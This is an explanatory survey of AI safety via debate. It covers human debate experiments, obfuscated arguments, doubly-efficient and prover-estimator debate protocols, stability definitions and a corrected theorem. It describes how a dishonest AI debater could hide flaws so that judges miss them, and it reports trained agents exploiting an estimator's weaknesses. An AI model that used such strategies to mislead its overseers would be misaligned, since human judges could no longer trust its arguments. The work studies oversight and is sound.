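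The second reply gives up the original ambition of debate but is still useful for long arguments. If a legal or medical argument has 2,000 steps, no judge will read them all, but a model might well check each one. The checker would then need to be reliable on every step, like the judge in the 2018 proof.

### Human debates in 2023

Three years later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), from New York University, reported the kind of statistics that the OpenAI tests lacked. The debates were about questions on science-fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software guaranteed to be accurate. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates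 from the university's debating team.

To measure what the opponent contributes, the researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |

A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. Without an opponent, dishonest experts fooled the judge 40% of the time.

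Michael and colleagues also reviewed the roughly 25 debates that the judge got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the judge's latest reasoning. The researchers expect honest debaters to leave out important evidence less often as debaters get better. That may be right, but the researchers acknowledge that dishonest debaters would get better too.

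Judges were overconfident when they felt most certain. When they gave one answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right only 88% of the time. Dishonest debaters therefore sometimes won completely, when judges could have limited the damage by expressing some doubt.

The study is good evidence that an opponent helps when the dispute is about what a text contains, but it is little evidence about obfuscated arguments. If Alice misrepresents the story, Bob can search it and quote the passage that contradicts her. There was no such text to search for the physics arguments. Michael also mentions the study's use of a single type of question as a caveat in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

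Michael and colleagues also warn that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on it too early, a weakness the OpenAI team had expected of any human test. They can't rule this out by reading the debates, because they would have to invent the missing strategy and guess whether it would have fooled the judge. They think finding out may take skilled AI debaters under much more pressure to win.

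### What testing added to the theory

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best way to play a debate may be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano claim only one new observation, which is that dishonest debaters can often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and make them look like honest play. This matters because the tests suggested that the problem can arise even in a puzzle about a floating iceberg. Before then, designers could reasonably hope to avoid it by excluding questions about factoring and the like.

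The evidence for this is weaker than its influence on later work might suggest. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written several obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could get good at writing them with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said that nobody had checked this systematically and that she would be excited to see it done. A fairly cheap experiment would be to give physicists a mixture of honest and obfuscated arguments and count how often they find the error. If they usually found it, that wouldn't settle the question, because models may be better than people at writing such arguments.

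The 2019 procedure was useful because it required an exact description of why a dishonest strategy had won. That description turned one confusing debate into a method for building similar arguments on any subject, and the logical version made it possible to calculate how quickly the chance of finding the error shrinks. A count of wins and losses might have shown only that the honest side lost too many debates about pipes, which the team might have blamed on careless judges or weak debaters.

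Barnes told Filan that changes to the rules had dealt with problems such as ambiguity, but that obfuscated arguments would need a completely different approach. She and Christiano turned to methods for checking what a model has learned from data. Other researchers went back to the rules and found protocols that exclude many obfuscated arguments but require stronger assumptions about the honest ones.

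## Guarantees for debaters with limited computing power

One way to stop Alice from hiding a flaw where Bob can't find it is to make her write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check one at a time. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under this rule the honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than it would take to answer the question without a debate, and the judge needs few human answers. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

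The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computing power, as in the 2018 proof, but the honest debater now has to win with a realistic amount.

### Putting every step on paper

Suppose the instructions for the review of research on caffeine and learning take 5,000 steps to follow, and 400 of these steps ask whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. In the simplest version of the protocol, everyone would give the same answer to each of these 400 questions. The debate then has three stages:

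1. Alice writes a record of all 5,000 steps. Where the instructions call for human judgement, she writes what she predicts a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step, asking a person if it needs judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

An honest Alice follows the instructions, so any step Bob picks will pass. If Alice's conclusion is false, an honest Bob follows the instructions himself and compares his record with hers. Alice's first entry that differs from his must be wrong, because everything it depends on is correct. Bob points to it and wins, and the judge has to ask only one question instead of 400.

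In the general result, T is the number of steps and l is the length of the longest question that the instructions require asking a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater always wins using O(T log T) operations, meaning at most some constant times T log T. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in a long record. The judge needs O(l log T) operations and a number of human answers that does not grow with T.

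Alice can also write the instructions herself. She proposes a plan, justifies each part, and carries it out. Bob can challenge any step of the justification or the work. The same guarantee holds as long as a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody can afford to have experts read every draft. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws containing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. With an equally skilled lawyer as Bob, the judge would only have to look at the phrase Bob pointed to.

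This example also shows why a single question may take a lot of work to answer. A phrase in a law may be harmless on its own but dangerous in combination with three other statutes, and the judge then has to read all of them. The theorem limits the number of questions, but l can be as long as the subject requires.

### Why obfuscation fails, and the price of stopping it

Under this rule, Alice can't use her argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, because she would have to write out a division for every candidate up to the square root, which is more than 10^308 divisions. The honest argument that the number isn't prime is short enough to write out, because the quick test takes only a few thousand multiplications.

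An argument with one false claim among 1,024 also fails, provided that a person could check each claim. Bob checks all 1,024 claims and points to the false one, instead of guessing which half to dispute. He has enough computing power to do this because checking the record takes him about as long as it took Alice to write it.

The drawback is the length of the record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later illustrated this with an AI system that writes software, which would have to document how and why every piece of the code works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

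Suppose a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps. Each step uses an expert shortcut that a layperson can't judge, but explaining the shortcut takes 1,000 steps that a layperson can judge. The full record then has a million steps. If the steps in those explanations were also expert shortcuts that took 1,000 steps each to explain, the record would have a billion. In that second case, a debate that expanded only the disputed shortcut at each level would need 3,000 steps, but the obvious protocols of this kind fail against obfuscated arguments.

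The human version of an argument could be much longer than the AI version. Human and AI reasoning are both computations, and a widely held view in computer science is that any computation can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the polynomial could be n^100, in which case ten steps for the AI would become 10^100 for a person.

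The 2023 theorems stay within MA, the limit that Barnes and Christiano had reached in 2020. They add that a person needs to check only a tiny part of the written argument.

Barnes and Christiano had also argued that if everything is written out, designers could skip the debate and run a model of a human checker over every step. The objection is reasonable, because an honest Bob is already such a checker. But the debate adds a reward for Bob when he finds real errors, and a real person to decide when he and Alice disagree about what a person would say.

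Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and acknowledge that this may overestimate the debaters' ability. They leave open whether the results survive if the predictions are only approximately right, or if people answer some questions wrongly. They also plan to ask people only during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, but Alice's answer stands unless Bob objects, so no human will catch a kind of error that Bob has learned to miss.

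### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by treating each answer as coming from a person picked at random. If 60% of experts think a study has a clear flaw, the correct entry is "yes" with probability 60%.

Simply letting Alice choose an answer that some people would give would bring back the problem from 2018 in which she reports heads for every one of a million coin flips. The 2023 protocol solves this problem by having her state probabilities and then taking the choice out of her hands. At each step:

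1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the entries so far.
2. A fresh copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
3. The two numbers are added, and any whole part is dropped. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the entry is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate and challenge the probability Alice stated.

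If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts the question to many people. Alice loses if the share who say "yes" is too far from her figure, and wins otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it.

Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. The copies supply 0.62 and 0.71, which add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the study is recorded as flawed. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is also truly random, so one honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair. Alice can no longer report that a million coin flips all came up heads. If she gives the true probability of 50%, about half the flips come up tails, and if she gives 100%, Bob stops the debate and wins.

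### Small distortions that add up

Alice can still distort every probability by an amount too small for Bob and the judge to detect. In a long argument, these distortions could add up to a false conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for instructions whose outcome isn't too sensitive to small changes in people's answers. This requirement is called the Lipschitz condition, after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function can change.

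Let O be the way people really answer, and O′ any other way they might answer. The instructions are K-Lipschitz if

|P(final "yes" with O) − P(final "yes" with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any single question),

whatever the instructions are applied to. Here each difference is between two probabilities of answering "yes". If K is 2, changing every answer's probability by up to one percentage point changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than two points.

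Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a survey. The first is the average answer, which moves by one percentage point if everyone's chance of saying "yes" shifts by one point. The second is whether an odd number of people said "yes", and small errors in those chances can change this result greatly. If all 100 people in a survey would certainly say "no", the chance of an odd number is zero. If each person instead has a 1% chance of saying "yes", it rises to (1 − 0.98^100)/2, or about 43%.

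Losing a survey like that would not matter, but some ordinary arguments are just as sensitive. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each judged by one person picked at random, and fails if anyone rejects a step. If each step has a 99% chance of acceptance, the argument passes 37% of the time. At 98%, it passes only 13% of the time. Asking five people about each step and following the majority raises these pass rates to 99.9% and 99.2%, but this helps only where most people agree. If opinion on a crucial step is split almost evenly, a small distortion can still reverse the result.

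Under the Lipschitz condition, the theorem for uncertain judgement is as follows. Suppose that following the instructions honestly gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. Then the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | O(K²T log T) |
| Judge's computing time | O(K² + l log T) |
| Human answers | O(K²) |

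The 3/5 figure falls short of certainty mostly because the instructions themselves can be wrong up to a third of the time. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) explains that the figure only needs to exceed one half. The judge could reach the right answer 99% of the time by repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict.

The designer saves human effort when K is much smaller than the square root of T. Any set of instructions meets the condition for some K roughly proportional to T, but the theorem then requires more human answers than checking every step would.

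### What the constants come to

The number of human answers doesn't depend on T, but the constants in the proof make it enormous. When Bob makes a challenge, the judge collects 192 × d² × ln(100) answers, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, this is about 20 million answers to one question, and for K = 10 it is about 2 billion.

The judge needs so many human answers because the tolerances are small. With K = 1, an honest Bob stops the debate when his own estimate differs from Alice's figure by at least a third of a percentage point. The judge then rules against Alice if the human answers differ from her figure by at least a sixth of a point. Alice can therefore shift every probability by almost a quarter of a point, and Bob will almost never object. But because K is 1, these shifts together change the final probability by less than one point.

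Looser tolerances would probably work too. An opinion poll can estimate a percentage to within about three points from 1,000 answers. When K is 1, distortions of a few points can't raise a one-third chance above one half. But settling one challenge in one training debate would then take 1,000 people who can judge a study's methods, and finding them would be very expensive.

The honest debaters have a similar problem. In the proof, they estimate each probability from about 80 million simulated human answers when the argument has a million steps. A model that could state accurate probabilities directly wouldn't need these simulations.

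The mathematics is reliable, because the researchers checked the main theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The published code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions each party asks, but not its other computing requirements. The checked version also takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so it doesn't cover the method of drawing them through copies, but that method is simple enough that the omission hardly matters. The main uncertainty is whether human judgement and trained debaters fit the model.

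### Why the judge needs two debaters

Questioning a single AI system would be simpler, but the method behind IP = PSPACE can't handle human judgement, because it requires the judge to turn the whole computation into arithmetic.

The judge can turn a claim about a computation into a claim about a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the usual answers for 0 and 1, but the judge can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as 17 or 5,000. If the claim about the polynomial is false, the judge can usually catch it by checking a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable can agree at no more than 100 points, so if the judge picks one of a million values at random, a false polynomial gives the right value with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

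Suppose one part of the computation is the question "Would a person find a clear flaw in this study?" A computer stores the study as a string of 0s and 1s, and a person can read the study and answer. But no study has 17 as its first digit, so a person can't answer the question for that value, and the judge can't finish the calculation.

A theorem "relativises" if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, neither does the PCP theorem, which shows how to encode a written proof so that a judge can test it by reading three random bits. A theorem generally has to relativise if people hope to apply it to human judges.

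The 2018 debate theorem still holds when some steps of a computation are black boxes, such as a person's judgment. The debate narrows the dispute to one step without looking inside any of the others, and if that step is a question for a person, the judge asks a person. Black boxes make a similar difference for the larger class NEXP. Without them, a judge can settle these problems by questioning two systems that can't communicate, even if they are working together, but with them the known method is cross-examination between two opponents.

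Relativising isn't enough to make a protocol work, since the 2018 theorem relativises and obfuscated arguments still defeat its protocol in practice. It also isn't always necessary, because methods that question a single system are available when software can do all the checking, as it can for a formal mathematical proof.

Even then, an opponent can reduce the judge's work. For a computation that uses S bits of memory and takes T steps, this work grows roughly with S² in the best single-system method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, and with S log T in the halving debate. For a million bits of memory and a billion steps, that is about a trillion operations compared with 30 million, ignoring constants and some smaller factors.

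### How little the judge has to read

The 2026 paper *Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's effort by the number of bits read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read from the question and the debate to guarantee the right verdict when one side plays honestly and well. For questions n bits long, their main theorem is

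PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by also giving the computer a polynomial-length string of advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The theorem therefore means that a judge who reads only O(log n) bits can settle exactly the questions that polynomial-time judges can settle in polynomial-length debates when given the same kind of advice.

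One half of the proof uses the rule about logic gates from the discussion of the 2018 theorem.

The other half is a counting argument. Each bit the judge reads is 0 or 1, and its value can change where the judge looks next. A judge who reads ℓ bits in one debate can therefore look at fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If ℓ is 3 log₂ n, this is fewer than n³ places. The debaters can leave out every round the judge would never look at, which makes the debate polynomially long. A table of where the judge looks next is also short enough to supply as advice.

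The same counting shows that ℓ must be at least log₂ n if the answer can depend on any bit of the question, because the judge must be able to reach all n bits. For example, to decide whether a million-bit string contains an odd number of 1s, the judge needs at least 20 bits. About a million two-input gates can do this calculation, so Alice and Bob's protocol needs only 23. A judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least 17.

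It is hard to prove that any problem in NP requires much more reading than this minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a problem in NP needed at least log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit that solves it would have at least 8n gates. The best lower bound they knew of for such problems was about 5n gates, and improving it is famously difficult.

Unlike the 2023 results, this theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge's procedure is known exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list realistic debaters and questions about human values as open problems. For questions that the honest debater can answer in polynomial time, the 2023 protocol already keeps the honest debater efficient and requires the judge to read very little. For harder problems in PSPACE, a judge who reads 60 bits may still depend on Bob being able to search an exponentially long computation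 for the mistake.

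## Prover-estimator debate: making hidden flaws unprofitable

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the mistake. To get more than a small initial reward, Alice has to point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A flaw that neither side can find, which helped Alice in the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, leaves her with almost no reward under these rules.

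Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares a hidden flaw to a code submission that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its programmer may not know where they are. A reviewer who has to name a faulty line may fail, but can easily say that the function is 80% likely to contain a bug.

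### A round and its rewards

Alice first answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small opening payment in proportion to the probability that Bob gave her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each one, which can depend on the answers to earlier ones.
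3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right.
4. The judge works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in the same proportion. She gets nothing for "about right".
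5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last split, a person judges the remaining sub-claim directly, and this verdict replaces the implied probability in step 4. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the full protocol, software draws one set of answers from Bob's probabilities and scores the players by what those answers imply, which gives the same scores on average.

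The stakes rise each round, at a rate that depends on how fragile Alice's arguments may be. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × (largest probability that any single sub-claim is wrong),

even when the errors are linked. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the opening payment is at most 1/256, and the stakes in the following rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and Alice says so, but Bob dishonestly gives it a probability of 20%, which is 80 points too low. Alice says "too low". If Bob then gives honest probabilities for her sub-claims, they imply 100%, and she gains 80% of the 1/64 stake, or 1/80. Bob can avoid this by giving the sub-claims false probabilities that also imply 20%. But Alice's argument is stable, so at least one of these probabilities must be off by at least 20 points. Alice picks that sub-claim, and the next stake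 is four times as high.

| When Bob returns to the truth | Stake | Bob's error at that point, at least | Alice's gain, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1/64 | 80 points | 1/80 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 20 points | 1/80 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 5 points | 1/80 |
| Never (a person decides) | 1 | 1.25 points | 1/80 |

Bob can't reduce his loss by dividing his lie into many small errors, because the stakes rise as fast as the errors can shrink. His best strategy is to tell the truth from the start and lose only the opening 1/256.

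### A flaw that nobody can find

Now suppose Alice lies and claims again that RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to its square root. She splits this range into ten parts that seem equally likely to contain the factor. Bob knows her claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%, but he doesn't know which part contains the factor.

He says that each part has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one part contains a factor. These figures imply that Alice's claim is certainly false, which matches his 0%, so she gains nothing from the comparison.

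Alice then picks a part. Nine times out of ten it contains no factor, so Bob's 90% is 10 points too low. One time in ten it contains the factor, so his 90% is 90 points too high. If she always says "too low", her average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 points, and always saying "too high" does no better.

Splitting the part again doesn't help Alice. Bob now gives each of the ten smaller parts a 1% chance of containing the factor, or 0.1% after another split. With q parts at each split, he is usually off by 1/q, then by 1/q², then by 1/q³. The stakes rise only fourfold each time, and the rare cases in which he is badly wrong cancel her small gains. Alice averages zero, although she could have earned 1/256 for the truth if she had a stable argument for it.

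### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness half of the theorem states that if an honest Alice has a stable argument with d levels and can answer every sub-claim in it, she earns at least ρ^−(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

For soundness, take any strategy that Alice might use. Bob has a reply that holds her average reward over the training questions to at most

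P(Alice's answer is correct) × ρ^−(d+1) + η.

The error term η can be as small as the designer likes, but Bob's work grows with 1/η².

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. If she answers a fraction w of the questions wrongly, she earns at most (1 − w)/256 + η. In a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she therefore answers at most a fraction 256η of the questions wrongly. Keeping this below 1% requires η = 1/25,600, which makes 1/η² about 655 million. Adding a fourth level would cut the honest reward to 1/1,024 and multiply Bob's work by about 16.

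Designers could also use the soundness bound to check whether training has worked, without knowing the right answers. If Alice's average reward is 90% of 1/256 and η is 1/25,600, she must be right on at least 89% of the questions. A much lower reward means that either training failed or the questions don't have stable arguments.

This check depends on Bob playing a good reply, because a lying Alice can also earn a high reward against a badly trained Bob. This is a real risk, since *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that trained agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

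### Probabilities that Alice can't beat

In the factoring example, Bob could work out good probabilities because the parts were alike. Alice's sub-claims usually differ in ways that she partly understands, and Bob needs probabilities that leave her nothing to exploit. The proof that he can find them builds on an idea from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020).

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain for each day. For each day, a tester sees the forecast and an outcome, which is either the real weather or the result of a coin toss weighted by the forecast. The forecasts are indistinguishable from the truth, for a given set of tests, if for every test in the set

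|P(test accepts the real outcome) − P(test accepts the simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day will pass a test that ignores the season but may fail one that compares January with July. A forecaster can therefore pass without knowing whether it will rain tomorrow, as long as they know as much about rain as the tests can detect.

The tests in the debate are made from Alice's own strategy. If she can't distinguish the true answers from answers drawn using Bob's probabilities, she earns about as much betting on the true answers as on the drawn ones. Betting on the drawn answers gains her nothing on average, because Bob's probabilities are exactly right for them.

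The proof finds suitable probabilities by correcting a first guess, such as 50% for everything. If some way of betting gains Alice more than δ on average, Bob moves his probabilities slightly in the direction of her bets. For a single yes-or-no claim, each correction can reduce the average squared distance between his probabilities and the truth by at least δ². This distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so Bob needs at most 1/δ² corrections. He can apply them to a new question by working out how Alice would have bet at each stage, so his work grows with the inverse square of the error.

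Nobody can carry out this procedure, because measuring Alice's gain requires the true answers to sub-claims that may be impossible to settle in practice. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists for Bob, but training has to find it some other way.

The limit on size in the 2025 proof is also a problem because it grows exponentially with q, the number of sub-claims in each split. It contains a factor of 4^q because the proof keeps track of every combination of answers. That factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and about 10^54 for 90. A trained Bob might need far less, but the proof is useful only for splits into a few sub-claims.

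A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem gives both debaters the same set of methods, which corresponds to using the same or similar models. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things if the models are similar and Bob can also see her context or internal computations. If Alice is a different or stronger model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against. He concluded that any result like this needs some form of "B knows what A knows".

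Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about systematic human bias. Suppose people tend to call unpleasant claims false and pleasant ones true. Alice writes the sub-claims and picks which ones to pursue, so she can word them to make people's answers contradict one another. If Bob predicts those answers, his probabilities are inconsistent, and if he keeps his probabilities consistent, the person in the last round disagrees with him. Alice can exploit either outcome. Irving agreed that biased judgement is a big issue and said that some protocols might be able to withstand certain kinds of bias.

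### Which true arguments are stable

Li and colleagues give the example of a conclusion decided by majority vote, with two thirds of the sub-claims supporting it. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that caffeine helps students learn, and the judge accepts that conclusion if more than half of the studies support it. At least 15 of the 60 findings would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, an average of 0.6 are wrong, so the chance that 15 or more are wrong is at most 4% (0.6/15). That is four times the 1% chance of error in each finding, so this argument has ρ = 4.

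If the conclusion instead requires all 60 findings to be right, it can be wrong up to 60% of the time, and ρ is 60. Step-by-step proofs have this form, and so do claims that something is free of faults. For example, the claim that a program with 1,000 parts has no security hole requires every part to be sound, so ρ is 1,000, whereas the claim that it has a security hole requires only one true example, so ρ is 1.

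Alice can lower ρ to 10 by splitting the program into ten groups, each group into ten smaller ones, and each smaller group into ten parts. But this takes three levels, so her guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/10,000, which is less than the 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single faulty part by picking one at random. For arguments like this, the protocol has no advantage over random checking.

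*How to Avoid Debate* defends a similar requirement for a method that checks a single AI system. People make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change doesn't mean much. The paper suggests adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. Researchers who combine the results of many studies do something similar when they leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. This defence is convincing for questions that involve weighing evidence, but less so for proofs and software, where one real error can overturn a conclusion no matter how carefully people judge.

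Brown-Cohen and colleagues' soundness bound doesn't require stability. If Alice defends a wrong answer with a fragile argument, she still earns almost nothing, so Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. However, if the right answer has only fragile arguments, she may earn nothing for defending it either, in which case the protocol gives her no reason to tell the truth.

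### The mistake in the first version

The 2025 theorem used a different definition of stability, in which the conclusion had to be less uncertain than the most uncertain sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving described an argument in which Bob should be, say, 95% sure of the conclusion if he is 90% sure of each sub-claim. Such confidence is reasonable when the evidence is independent. If nine studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion needs five of them to be right, independent errors will overturn it about 0.09% of the time.

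But Bob doesn't have to treat the errors as independent. He can say there is a 90% chance that all nine studies are right and a 10% chance that all nine are wrong, perhaps because they used the same faulty test. He is then 90% sure of each study but no surer of the conclusion. He can cast more doubt on the conclusion by saying there is an 18% chance that exactly five of the studies are wrong, without knowing which five. Each study still has only a 10% chance of being wrong (18% × 5/9), but the conclusion now has an 18% chance of being wrong.

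The old definition ignored cases like these because it considered only probabilities that stay close to the truth whatever the answers to earlier sub-claims. Suppose all nine studies are in fact right, and Bob says they are either all right or all wrong. If the first study came out wrong, he would say the other eight are certainly wrong too, which is as far from the truth as possible.

Alice will usually not see this, because the software draws only one set of answers, and nine times out of ten the first study comes out right. Bob's probabilities are then 90% for the first study and 100% for the others, so none is off by more than ten points. The completeness proof wrongly assumed from this that all of Bob's probabilities were close to the truth, including those for answers that never came up, so it failed to guarantee an honest Alice her reward.

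The repaired definition of stability, given by the formula above, allows for linked errors. Li and colleagues showed that stability in this sense is equivalent to low fractional block sensitivity, and used that to build a protocol with a stronger equilibrium. Under the new definition ρ can't be below 1, since Bob can always claim that all the errors happen together. Errors can therefore grow from one level to the next, and the stakes have to rise by the same factor.

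The new definition also undermines one of the main reasons to expect stable arguments to be common. The 2025 work included a proof that a stable argument exists whenever every human judgement it relies on has enough independent evidence behind it. The proof adapted John von Neumann's method of using majority votes to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

Suppose a conclusion requires ten claims to be true, and each claim depends on a majority of nine studies. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims fails because five of its nine studies are wrong, but that he doesn't know which claim or which studies. Each study then has only a 1 in 18 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is at least 18. With only one study per claim, it would have been 10. Majority voting makes a conclusion more reliable if the errors are independent, but nothing in the protocol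 stops Bob from claiming that they are linked.

A corrected theorem took 13 months to appear. Early readers of the 2025 post asked whether real arguments are stable, which is an important question but wouldn't have exposed this gap. Human debates probably wouldn't have exposed it either, because Bob has to link his probabilities in a particular way to exploit it. A program such as Lean, which checked the main theorem of the 2023 paper, would have rejected the faulty step. Computer checking is particularly valuable for this kind of theorem, because people would rely on the theorem to rule out strategies they haven't thought of and so can't test.

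### How much of the 2020 problem remains

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change how serious people consider obfuscated arguments to be. She called the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why she didn't see the result as more significant, since it showed that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness.

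Barnes replied that she had always seen them as a completeness problem. A judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also throws out honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

The RSA-2048 example supports Barnes. The honest argument that RSA-2048 isn't prime takes thousands of steps, all of which must be right. If Alice splits 4,096 steps into four groups at each of six levels, ρ is 4 and her guaranteed reward is 1/16,384. Yet the argument deserves more trust than that reward suggests, because mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed step is correct. Barnes would like a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument if the debaters could easily tell which branch contained a flaw, and rejects it if they couldn't.

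She also thought the problem might be rare. Her method of building obfuscated arguments may not work for every false claim, and the honest debaters in her tests might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence for this question.

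Irving thought that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes preferred experiments with well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and wanted researchers to ask whether the verdicts are very reliably correct. If researchers only look for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline, they need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

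## Sensitivity checks: rejecting arguments that one hidden error could overturn

Prover-estimator debate penalizes fragile arguments indirectly, by letting Bob cast doubt on them without finding a flaw. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a more direct method. Bob calculates how easily errors among Alice's sub-claims could overturn her conclusion. If it is too easy to overturn, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of her sub-claims at random, with odds set by the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. He doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false or how likely each one is to be true.

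### How a debate runs

Suppose an AI agent has done a social science research project, and Alice defends its claim that a statistical assumption holds. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for drawing conclusions from sub-claims. In this example, the rule is that the assumption holds if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The designer also sets ρ, the highest sensitivity that an argument may have, and d, the number of levels.

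Alice first answers the question. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and answers "yes" or "no" to each. If her answers don't imply the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and it becomes the current claim.

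After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

An honest Alice wins every time if she knows all the answers and her argument passes the check at each level, because whatever Bob draws is true. She also no longer has to work out which of Bob's probabilities is furthest from the truth. Prover-estimator debate requires this, and AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* had listed loosening the requirement as an open problem.

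### Measuring sensitivity

A group of sub-claims is an error set if the conclusion would be reversed were Alice wrong about all of them and right about the rest. If she says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, her sub-claims about any 17 of those 66 form an error set, because only 49 supporting papers would remain, one short of a majority.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how many ways an argument has of failing, without counting any one sub-claim too heavily. Bob gives each error set B a weight w_B of zero or more, and tries to

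maximise Σ w_B, where for each sub-claim the weights of the error sets containing it add up to at most 1.

The largest total he can reach is the sensitivity. A high value means that a lie can hide in many different places.

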